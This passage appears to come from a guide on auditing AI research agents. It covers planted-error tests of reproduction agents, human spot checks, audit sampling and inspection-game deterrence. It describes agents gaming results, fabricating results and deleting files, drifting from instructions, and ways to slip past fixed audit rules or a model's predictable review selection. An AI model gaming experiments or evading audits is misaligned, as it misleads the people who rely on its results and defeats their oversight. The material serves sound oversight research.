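1. Collect results that people have reproduced from the same files.
2. Make faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a score that is 2.7 points too high or an undisclosed step in the code.
3. Mix the sound and faulty results, and give the agent its usual instructions, materials and time limit.
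4. Count its verdicts separately for the two groups.
5. Repeat the test several times, since the same agent may reach a different verdict on the next run.

The organisation should include some planted errors that a reproduction can't expose, such as leaked test data, and score these separately. Otherwise it won't know whether the agent missed an error by mistake or because a reproduction couldn't have exposed it.

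Suppose the agent gets 50 sound results and 50 faulty ones.

| | "Reproduced" | "Refuted" | "Undetermined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sound results | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 50 faulty results | 4 | 31 | 15 |

When gaming is rare, the agent's confirmations deserve much more trust than its refutations, by Bayes' rule, even though it makes both kinds of error at similar rates. It confirms 8% of the faulty results and refutes 10% of the sound ones. Of the month's 200 experiments, 10 were gamed. The agent would confirm 114 sound results and about one gamed one. It would refute 19 sound results and about six gamed ones, so about three out of four refutations would be wrong.

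A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that an agent rarely makes errors. If an agent makes no errors on n independent cases, the 95% upper limit for its true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 26% for ten cases, 10% for 30 and 3% for 100. Both agents in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues recognised all ten impossible tasks when they had only the code and data, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about a quarter.

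Testing an agent on results known to be good measures how often it wrongly refutes them. *Automating computational reproducibility in social science* (2026) took five studies whose code gave the published results and broke the code, with damage ranging from simple faults to missing logic. With the simpler of two repair methods, language models recovered the results in 31% to 79% of runs, depending on the fault and the information in the prompt. If those models had counted every unrecovered result as refuted, they would have rejected sound studies in 21% to 69% of runs. The known cases in *ReplicatorBench* (2026) are instead 19 papers in the social and behavioural sciences that human experts had already tried to replicate.

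Tests with planted errors measure recall (the detection rate). Precision, the share of flags that are correct, needs real papers, because the number of planted errors is artificial. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, therefore measured the two separately. For precision, people reviewed all 316 issues that an AI checker had flagged in 60 papers. For recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and ran the checker on each paper three times. Queen and colleagues gave every corrupted claim an identifier so that scoring could be automatic. They also had to compare claims of similar difficulty, because planted errors were harder to find in some research agents' work than in others'.

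AI verifiers, which look for errors in papers, have made their largest recent gains on CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a benchmark of economics papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) used it to test 80 verifier configurations on papers about the effects of public policies. Early reasoning models, from about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

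That 99% applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains more. This is a serious limitation because the FabScore audit found an average of about ten mismatched claims in each AI-written paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall. They also found the verifiers' confidence scores too poorly calibrated for deciding which papers can skip human review. CRED tests verifiers that look for errors, so its figures can't replace a test of agents that repeat experiments.

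Error rates also go out of date quickly. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), agents had to give social science papers one of four reproducibility ratings. The best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and a redesigned agent reached 36.6%. An organisation should measure the error rate again whenever it changes the agent's model, harness or prompt.

### Why two copies of a model are not two witnesses

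Running a second reproduction agent can reduce errors. If each agent wrongly confirms 20% of faulty results and their errors are independent, both confirm 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them.

Two agents built on the same model may instead share a blind spot. Suppose that 15% of faulty results are of a kind that the model always accepts. Both agents then confirm all of these. Each agent's overall rate is still 20%, so it must also confirm a share e of the other 85%, where

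0.15 + 0.85e = 0.20,

which gives e = 0.059. If the errors outside the blind spot are independent, both agents confirm 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059², or 15.3%, of the faulty results. Adding more copies hardly helps.

| Agents that all confirm | Faulty results that pass, independent errors | Faulty results that pass, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
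| 5 | 0.03% | 15.0% |

An organisation can estimate the blind spot by giving both agents the same set of faulty results. If each agent wrongly confirms a share p and both wrongly confirm a share j, this model gives

blind spot = (j − p²) / (1 − 2p + j).

For example, if each agent errs on 20 of 100 faulty results and both err on the same 10, j is 10% and the blind spot is 0.06/0.70, or about 9%. If their errors were independent, both would err on only about four of the same results.

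Agents that use different methods can still make the same mistake. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a companion to the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, examined how much agents vary when they analyse the same data. According to the summary in *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), the agents had an open-ended task about immigration and social policy. Over 20 runs, Codex's methods were as varied as those of human researchers, and Claude Code produced nearly three times as many distinct specifications as the humans. When the agents were told to act as researchers opposed to immigration, their methods changed but their average estimates and final verdicts did not. That stability is reassuring if the verdicts are right, but the variety of methods would not have revealed an error they shared.

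Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap in errors, but any agent may still be misled by the materials, such as a configuration file that contradicts the paper. It therefore helps to vary the materials too, for instance by pairing a rerun with a reimplementation. Errors can also come from the judge. In the ICML event, one model, GLM-5.2, graded every logbook, so a blind spot in that model could affect all of the verdicts, however many different agents had done the work.

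### A rule for verdicts

Since failures have so many causes, a reproduction agent needs a third verdict besides "reproduced" and "refuted".

| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | the agent ran the specified experiment at the specified scale, and the result is within the tolerance fixed in advance |
| Refuted | someone has located the cause of the failure and shown that it accounts for the difference |
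| Undetermined | anything else, with the reason and the work that remains |

The cause that refutes a result can be a fault in the code, an error in the data or a counterexample. In the classifier example, it is enough to show that the 82.7% comes from a scoring function that skips 60 messages. The cause can also be statistical, for instance if the 82.7% was the best of 40 logged scores and there is no gain on a large enough set of fresh messages. If a reimplementation averages 80% and the difference is unexplained, the result remains undetermined.

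An agent that fabricates a result and deletes its files leaves no cause to locate, so under this rule the result is "undetermined". The organisation shouldn't treat such a result as probably right or build on it. It should return the work to the research agent with a list of what is missing. If the agent can't supply it, the result stays unconfirmed, and nobody has to prove fabrication.

The rule would leave many cases undetermined, including most of the 327 unconfirmed runs in RECLAIM. Reproduction agents will avoid that verdict if it loses them points, as it did in the ICML event. An organisation that scores its agents should therefore give a well-documented "undetermined" more credit than a wrong verdict of either kind.

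## What human spot checks add

A result can be labelled "reproduced" even if the experiment was a poor test of the claim. Whether it was a good test depends on what the organisation wanted to know and what counts as a fair comparison in the field, so people should judge this. They should also decide whether a fault reported by an automated check is real, as the organisers of the ICML event did for every claimed falsification.

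| Judgment | Possible problem in the example |
|---|---|
| Does the experiment answer the question? | the organisation wants to sort next year's messages, but the test set is three years old |
| Is the baseline fair? | the agent tried 40 variants and never tuned the baseline |
| Does the conclusion follow? | the paper claims a better method for all text after testing it on one inbox |
| Is an automated flag right? | a model reports leaked test data, but the code opens the test file only for scoring |

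Agents produce much more work than people have time to check. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of coding agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate they would need months to review. It therefore makes sense to leave most of the tracing and rerunning to programs and agents, so that people can spend their time on the four judgments in the table.

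### Good engineering, poor research

An agent's work can fail on these judgments even when its code and records are in order. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 wrote the two rejected papers. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can control its personality traits. The other was about designing an alarm for when a model for tabular data loses accuracy on new data.

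The agent repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a script to reproduce all its results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in its logs or code that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. Tracing its results and rerunning its experiments would probably have revealed few problems. Yet the researchers who wrote the original studies reviewed the agent's two papers like conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

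David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality, objected that the traits "appear hand-picked" and that the agent had hardly justified its small training sets. The main measure was also close to circular, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then scored the model by counting words typical of that trait. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on the alarm, called its conclusion "a huge leap" because the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and inferred that no such signal could. The alarm the agent recommended instead largely repeated published methods. Both reviewers also found the writing so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered.

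The logs help explain these failures. Kirgis and colleagues name five recurring ones: the agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded uncreatively to problems in the design, failed to abandon dead ends, managed their time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions. For example, the agent on the personality project planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours.

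AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agent was still working. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. But the reviews listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as similarly important, so it added caveats where it needed a new experiment. The human reviewers mainly helped by recognising which faults were fatal. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have accepted a good one.

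The human reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Two questions are also a small sample. A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since.

### Flags that a person can check quickly

People can check an automated flag much faster if it comes with the exact location of the evidence. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, an agent that compares a paper's claims with its code. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers, and it could retrieve code for 87 of them. After a second pass that tried to refute each finding, AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Most involved code that was missing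 or didn't do what the paper described. Only 8% of papers had code that AuditOwl could locate for every result it traced. These were ordinary conference papers, so missing code isn't by itself evidence of gaming.

Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers. They considered two (1.7%) incorrect and twelve (10%) either incorrect or trivial. With two errors in 120 independent findings, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. The test measured how often a flag is right, not how many faults AuditOwl missed, so a paper with no flags still needs a spot check.

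Each finding cites a place in the paper and a place in the code, and about half come with a small program that tests the finding. Suppose a finding about the text classifier cites the sentence "we test on 1,000 messages" and a line of code that keeps only the first 200. A person can compare the two in a minute or so, then check the run log to confirm that the reported run used that line. With only a warning that the test might use a subset, the person would have to search the whole program. The papers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* came with a median of 18 code files, and one had 8,285.

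Easy checking also changes how people behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

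*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which agents checked 74 figures and 59 tables from 36 papers. People compared every regenerated figure with the published one and approved each of the 20 problems before it was reported publicly on GitHub.

### One hour on one experiment

People find few errors when they just read a paper and its code for an hour. Queen and colleagues gave eight machine learning researchers an agent-written paper with 36 planted errors. Four had only the paper and the code, and together they found one error. The other four also had the agent's full records and an audit agent that could answer questions about those records. They found an average of 3.5 errors each, about a tenth of the total. The groups were very small and the experimenters had removed the easiest errors, so these figures are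 rough, but they suggest that a short check should have specific tasks.

For the classifier, the hour could go as follows:

1. Take a position (10 minutes). Read the question and the main claim, but not the automated findings. Write down what a fair test would look like and what the paper ought to report.
2. Trace the headline number (10 minutes). Find the run behind the 82.7%, count the correct labels in its saved output, and note how many other runs are in the log.
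3. Read one data-loading path (15 minutes). Follow the test file from the line that opens it to the line that computes the score. Look for dropped messages and for any use of the file before scoring.
4. Inspect ten raw outputs (10 minutes). Read ten test messages with their true labels and both classifiers' predictions. Search the training file for a phrase from each message.
5. Challenge one assumption (10 minutes). Choose the one that would do the most damage if it were wrong, and write down a test of it that an agent can run later.
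6. Open the automated findings (5 minutes). Check the most serious flag at the location it cites, compare the rest with the notes from the first step, and record a verdict with reasons.

The first step comes before the automated findings because people who decide before seeing an AI's recommendation rely on it less, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. This step also helps people look for what is missing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. In the example, the list of what the paper should report would include the number of variants tried and how the agent tuned the baseline. Litvak tested only AI systems, so people may miss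 omissions too, but a written list gives them something to compare the paper with.

In the fourth step, the choice of outputs matters more than their number. Ten random outputs have a 65% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of all outputs, but only an 18% chance if it affects 2%. Suppose the variant got 60 messages right that the baseline got wrong, and the baseline got 33 right that the variant got wrong, which gives the reported gain of 27. Suppose 20 of those 60 are near copies of training messages. Ten messages drawn at random from all 1,000 would include at least one of those 20 about 18% of the time, while ten drawn from the 60 would include one about 99% of the time. The person should therefore draw most of the ten from the messages that produced the gain.

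In the example, the obvious assumption to check in the fifth step is that the baseline was as good as the agent could make it. If the log has 40 variants and one baseline run, the person can ask for a baseline chosen from 40 settings, which takes ten hours of GPU time but no further work from the person. In other fields, only a specialist may be able to see the weak assumption. In a genetics project run by Queen and colleagues, the agent had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, such as "CD". This made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. An audit agent later exposed the rule.

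Human spot checks can correct the automated check as well as the paper. In the experiment with planted errors, an audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and a participant pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict the report. The agent then withdrew its claim because the two numbers measured different things.

### How reliable the checkers are

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a criticism of a paper is right, and more often about how significant it is. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of scientists independently judged 908 criticisms of papers in their own fields. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on significance 59.9% of the time.

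The first figure is high partly because most of the criticisms were correct. If each scientist had accepted 89% of them at random, the two would have agreed about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.28. If each scientist rejected about 11% of the criticisms, these figures imply that when one rejected a criticism, the other did so only about a third of the time. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided data and came to 0.82. But agreement about the rejected criticisms is what matters when deciding which flags to dismiss, so a second person should confirm the dismissal of any serious flag.

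Human reviewers also raise false alarms, and some raise many more than others. The scientists judged that 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer were correct, compared with 79% for the worst. On average, a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first one's criticisms, so two people will usually find more problems than one.

Overall verdicts are even less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021 in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers should disagree less about narrow questions, such as whether the code drops any test messages, than about whether the work is good.

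Reviewers may also become less careful with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code changes by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical change hadn't become smaller, and approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell. Reviews also took much longer to arrive, which suggests a growing queue. These figures fit fatigue or habit, but reviewers may also have learned which changes were safe. The figures don't show how many faulty changes got through.

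Time pressure has a similar effect. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the agent produced its output. Some described long exchanges with an agent in which they hardly thought about the content, so a long review session is only weak evidence that the reviewer was careful.

An organisation can watch for these problems in its review records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists two warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated work takes no longer to review than simple work. It recommends moving people between tasks, and between work with and without AI help. A more direct test is to occasionally add an experiment with a known fault to each reviewer's queue, as with the reproduction agents, and count how many faults they catch. These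 should include omissions and confident but unsupported conclusions, not only wrong numbers, which programs already catch well.

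## Choosing which experiments to audit

Spending an hour checking each of the month's 200 experiments would take 200 hours of human time, not counting reruns or reimplementations. The organisation therefore has to choose which experiments get a full audit. Financial auditors also have to choose what to check, and the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates how they do it. Its *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to "less than 100 percent of the items" to evaluate some characteristic of all of them.

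The PCAOB separates two sources of uncertainty. Sampling risk arises because the auditor examines only some of the items. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, such as missing a fault in an item the auditor did examine.

### What a random sample finds

In a simple random sample, every experiment has the same chance of an audit. Suppose the organisation audits 20 of its 200 experiments, and 10 of the 200 involve gaming. The first gamed experiment escapes the sample with probability 180/200. If it does, the second escapes with probability 179/199, and so on. The chance that all ten escape is

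(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) = 0.34,

so the sample includes at least one gamed experiment 66% of the time.

If an audit detects 70% of gaming, each gamed experiment has a 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%, chance of being caught. If we treat the ten gamed experiments as independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.93^10, or 52%. The exact calculation, which accounts for the fixed sample size, also gives 52%.

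| Experiments audited, of 200 | Sample includes a gamed one | Audit catches at least one | Average number caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 30% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 66% | 52% | 0.7 |
| 40 | 90% | 78% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 3.5 |

Random audits are much better at revealing that gaming happens than at removing it. Even with 100 audits, the organisation would miss more than six of the ten gamed experiments on average.

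Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use the same reasoning to plan a different kind of audit, which tests whether the people responsible for AI-written research understand it. If a share r of the work would fail, the number of audits needed to find at least one failure with probability P is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − r),

rounded up. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to reach 90% and 90 to reach 99%. These figures assume that an audit never misses a failure. If it detects only 70% of them, r becomes 0.7r, and the 45 audits become 65.

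### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the organisation audits 20 experiments, using audits that would catch any gaming, and finds none. The upper limit on the ongoing gaming rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula as for a reproduction agent that makes no errors on n known cases. For 20 audits, the limit is about 14%. At that rate, 20 clean audits in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For this month's 200 experiments alone, the limit is 26 gamed experiments, or 13%. If the audits detect only 70% of gaming, the limit on the ongoing rate rises to about 20%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 clean audits, or 85 if they detect only 70% of gaming.

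The organisation should fix the number of audits in advance. Someone who recalculates the gaming rate after every audit and stops when the answer looks convincing will be wrong more often than the stated confidence suggests. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 evaluations of up to 3,000 agent tasks, calculating a new 95% interval after each task. In only 53.5% of the evaluations did the interval contain the true rate after every task. With a confidence sequence, a method designed for repeated checks, the figure was 99.5%, but the intervals were wider.

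### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the run log, not from a list of finished papers that the agent supplies. It's best to freeze the code and outputs before drawing the sample, so that the agent can't take more care over work it knows someone will check.

A random number generator should make the draw, because language models are bad at choosing at random. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari told four models to send about 1% of customer requests, selected at random, to human review. In the first batch of 1,008 requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol picked nine, close to the target, while the other three models picked between zero and four. But GPT-6 Sol's choices depended on the requests' identifiers, which are long numbers written in letters and digits. In a second batch of 1,008, it picked 17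 of the 18 requests whose identifiers were in the lowest 1% of the possible range, and none of the other 990. Anyone who knew this and could choose an identifier could avoid review.

When Ezaki and colleagues supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. A review was the correct choice for only six of those numbers, so the result is limited evidence that models reliably make rare selections. An ordinary program can make the whole selection without the model.

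### Signs that an experiment deserves an audit

When gaming is uncommon, most experiments picked at random for audit will be sound. Risk-targeted sampling makes auditors more likely to pick experiments with warning signs. Most of these signs are already in the log, so a program can score all 200 experiments with little compute.

| Signal | In the example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
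| A surprising gain | 2.7 points, when earlier changes gave half a point | the method is really better |
| Missing runs | ten hours on the bill, four runs in the log | the logger failed |
| Edits to the evaluation code | the agent changed the scoring function | it fixed a bug |
| Many attempts | 40 variants, one reported | the agent tuned carefully and disclosed it |
| Very few steps | a hard task finished in three commands | the model knew a standard solution |

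*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends looking at runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, because they may have used a shortcut. It also suggests checking runs that ended near a limit or with tool errors, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

High-stakes results should also get an audit, regardless of their risk score, even though high stakes aren't evidence of gaming. If the organisation is about to replace its working classifier because of the 82.7%, a missed error would do far more harm than one in an experiment that nobody will use.

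Auditors also have to check some of the experiments that the risk score rated as safe, to find out what it misses. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of programs that scan agents' transcripts for violations. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to have people review 25 transcripts that the scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. Violations were so rare that the researchers still struggled to find 100 confirmed cases, and their estimates of the detection rate remained imprecise.

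### How targeting distorts the gaming rate

Suppose the risk score marks 40 of the 200 experiments as high-risk. Of the 10 gamed experiments, 6 are in this group and 4 are among the other 160. The organisation audits 12 high-risk experiments and 8 of the rest, chosen at random within each group. For simplicity, assume for now that the audits are perfect.

On average, this sample contains 12 × 6/40 + 8 × 4/160 = 2 gamed experiments, twice as many as a simple random sample of 20. But estimating the gaming rate as 2 out of 20 gives 10%, when the true rate is 5%, because high-risk experiments are overrepresented in the sample.

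Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. Each gamed experiment that the audit finds counts as 1/p experiments, where p was its chance of selection:

estimated rate = (sum of 1/p over the gamed experiments found) / (total number of experiments).

Each high-risk experiment had a 12/40, or 30%, chance of selection, so it counts as 3.33. Each of the others had an 8/160, or 5%, chance, so it counts as 20. On average, the sample then gives an estimate of 1.8 × 3.33 + 0.2 × 20 = 10 gamed experiments, or 5% of the 200. The method works because an experiment with selection probability p enters the sample a share p of the time and then counts as 1/p, so its average contribution is p × 1/p = 1. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the risk score is poor, as long as the organisation knows the selection probabilities.

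Any single estimate can still be far off. If the audit finds two gamed experiments in the high-risk group and none in the low-risk group, the estimate is 6.67/200, or 3.3%. Finding one in the low-risk group as well would raise it to 13.3%. The table compares ways of dividing the 20 audits.

| High-risk audits | Other audits | Gamed experiments in the sample, on average | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate, on average | Standard deviation of the weighted rate |
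|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.0 | 5% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| 7 | 13 | 1.4 | 7% | 5% | 4.2 points |
| 12 | 8 | 2.0 | 10% | 5% | 4.7 points |
| 16 | 4 | 2.5 | 12.5% | 5% | 6.3 points |
| 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 15% | no valid estimate | – |

The 12 and 8 split seems a good choice here. It finds twice as much gaming as the proportional split in the first row, and its estimate is almost as precise. Auditing no low-risk experiments would make weighting impossible, because an experiment with no chance of being sampled can't be given a weight.

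If the aim is only to estimate the rate, the best split is close to 7 and 13. Ameur and colleagues derive the general rule that each experiment's audit probability should be proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is its chance of being gamed, but should never fall below a fixed minimum. Since nobody knows m at the start, they estimate it from a first round of random audits.

Weights are also necessary when an auditor balances a sample to cover more kinds of work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) selected 100 coding sessions from a pool of 716 by drawing from each software project in turn. A purely random draw would have taken about 30 of the 100 from a single project. Because the sample was balanced, its unweighted average would not describe the whole pool.

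### Using an AI judge's opinion of every experiment

An AI judge can read all 200 experiments, including the 180 that get no full audit. Ameur and colleagues show how to use its verdicts without relying on their accuracy. A model first predicts what an audit of each experiment would find, based on the judge's verdict and other features. The audits then measure how wrong these predictions are, and the weighted average error corrects the overall estimate. The corrected estimate is correct on average even when the predictions are bad, but better predictions make it more precise.

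The more common method measures the judge's error rates once and applies the same correction to every agent. This fails if the judge makes more mistakes on some agents' work than on others'. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges of web-browsing agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the sessions, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the single correction gave success rates that were wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. With random audits, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

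The audits make mistakes too, and weighting doesn't correct those. If they detect a share d of gamed experiments and wrongly flag a share f of sound ones, the corrected rate is

(flagged rate − f) / (d − f).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies a correction of this form to human auditors and notes that it increases the uncertainty. With d at 70% and f at 5%, the correction makes the standard error about 1.5 times as large.

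The correction can be large. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adjusts its estimates of underreporting to include what its examiners miss. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), this raised the estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. The IRS had not analysed why the undetected amount was so large.

### What tax audits show about targeting

The IRS audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, stratified by income and other features, to estimate how much tax goes unreported. It separately audits returns that look risky, to recover money. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew how much tax had gone unreported, and had each selection method choose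 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

| Method | Unreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Random, favouring high risk, with weights | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

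The weighted method first sorts returns into groups by predicted risk. It then picks a group, usually a high-risk one but sometimes a low-risk one, and draws a return from it at random. Audits chosen this way found nearly as much money as pure targeting and gave an estimate that was right on average. But the estimate had a standard deviation of 31%, so it could easily be off by a third in any one year. A small organisation with 20 audits a month should expect even less precision and pool several months of audits before drawing conclusions about its gaming rate.

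Choosing about 10% of audits at random and the rest by predicted amount also helped. This method found $41.3 million, and its average error fell to 6.1%. That error is still too large for an official statistic, but it might be acceptable to an organisation that mainly wants to catch gaming.

### Why some audits must stay random

A risk score reflects known kinds of gaming. If agents start gaming in a way that triggers none of its signals, targeted audits will miss it, and the falling number of detected cases will look like progress. The IRS uses random audits to discover new kinds of noncompliance and to train the model that selects its targeted audits.

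Agents can also learn to avoid audits that follow a fixed rule. Suppose the organisation audits every gain above two points and nothing else. An agent that games its way to a gain of 1.9 points will never face an audit. Even if no agent knows the rule, an organisation that keeps the prompts and models whose work passes will gradually favour those whose gaming stays below two points.

Selection can have this effect without anyone intending it. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated a population of labs. Those that published the most were more likely to have "child" labs that inherited their habits. Without audits, careless labs published more and multiplied, and 99.8% of the simulations ended with the highest possible rate of false positives. Careless research agents could spread in the same way if an organisation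 copies whichever configuration reports the most improvements.

Bodkin and colleagues also recommend selecting some audits at random, either overall or within each part of the organisation, so that results are comparable over time. They add that risk signals become important when failures are rare, because a small random sample will probably contain none. With the split into 12 and 8, every experiment has at least a 5% chance of selection, whatever its score.

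When an audit finds gaming, it makes sense to examine the same agent's other experiments. These follow-up audits should not count towards the estimated rate of gaming, because the organisation chose them after it had already found gaming by that agent.

### When audits deter gaming

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if they happen anyway, to detect them. Suppose gaming brings a gain G, the organisation audits a share a of experiments, an audit detects a share d of gaming, and getting caught costs F, including the loss of the gain. Gaming then pays G − a × d × F on average. It doesn't pay if

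G < a × d × F.

With 20 random audits and a detection rate of 70%, the chance of being audited and caught (a × d) is 7%, so the penalty has to be more than 14 times the gain. In the targeted design, the penalty has to be about 5 times the gain for a high-risk experiment and 29 times for a low-risk one. If no one audits low-risk experiments, no penalty is large enough for them.

Repeated inspection helps if a violation persists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the deficiencies in them. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% in one year and 69% over three. A gamed experiment usually goes through only one round of audits, so auditors get another chance to catch the gaming only if the agent repeats it in later work.

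Increasing the penalty can have less effect than the formula suggests, because auditors also respond to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which both agents and auditors adjust their behaviour. For example, suppose an auditor loses 1 point for each audit and gains 10 for each gamed experiment it catches. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of experiments are gamed. If gaming falls below that level, the auditor does fewer audits and gaming becomes attractive again. At equilibrium, 10% of experiments are gamed however large the penalty is. Doubling the penalty only halves the number of audits needed to keep agents indifferent between gaming and not gaming.

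An organisation can avoid this by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it.

### How a penalty reaches an AI agent

The deterrence condition was devised for people and firms, which can anticipate a penalty. A model that has finished training doesn't lose money or a career when an audit catches it gaming, and it will game just as often afterwards unless the model or its instructions change. A penalty can affect its behaviour in three ways.

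The first is training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. If audit results are part of the reward, G and F are amounts of reward, and gaming tends to become less common when G < a × d × F. The model doesn't need to know about the audits. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more probable. But rare penalties are a noisy signal. If a × d is 7%, a batch of ten gamed runs has a 48% chance of containing no penalties, and training on such a batch would reward gaming.

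Agarwal and colleagues also tested such training on a small coding model. One copy wrote programs or declined to answer, and another tried to write a test that would expose a bug. When a controller kept adjusting both copies' rewards, the share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, or with the first copy trained alone, it stayed at about 60%. They ran each method only once, and part of the improvement came from declining more often. On a separate set of 400 tasks, the model gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it solved fewer tasks.

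The organisation can also use audits to decide which agents to keep, with replacement as the penalty for gaming. This works only if audit results outweigh higher reported scores in that decision. Small samples make gaming hard to detect reliably. If audits catch 70% of gamed experiments, an agent that games 10% of its experiments still has a 23% chance of passing 20 random audits.

Finally, the organisation can tell the agent about the audits in its instructions. The effect then depends on how the model responds to the statement, not on the actual audit rate. Instructions can change behaviour. When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell. Announcing audits may not have a similar effect on every model, so the organisation can test each one by giving it the same tasks with and without the announcement.

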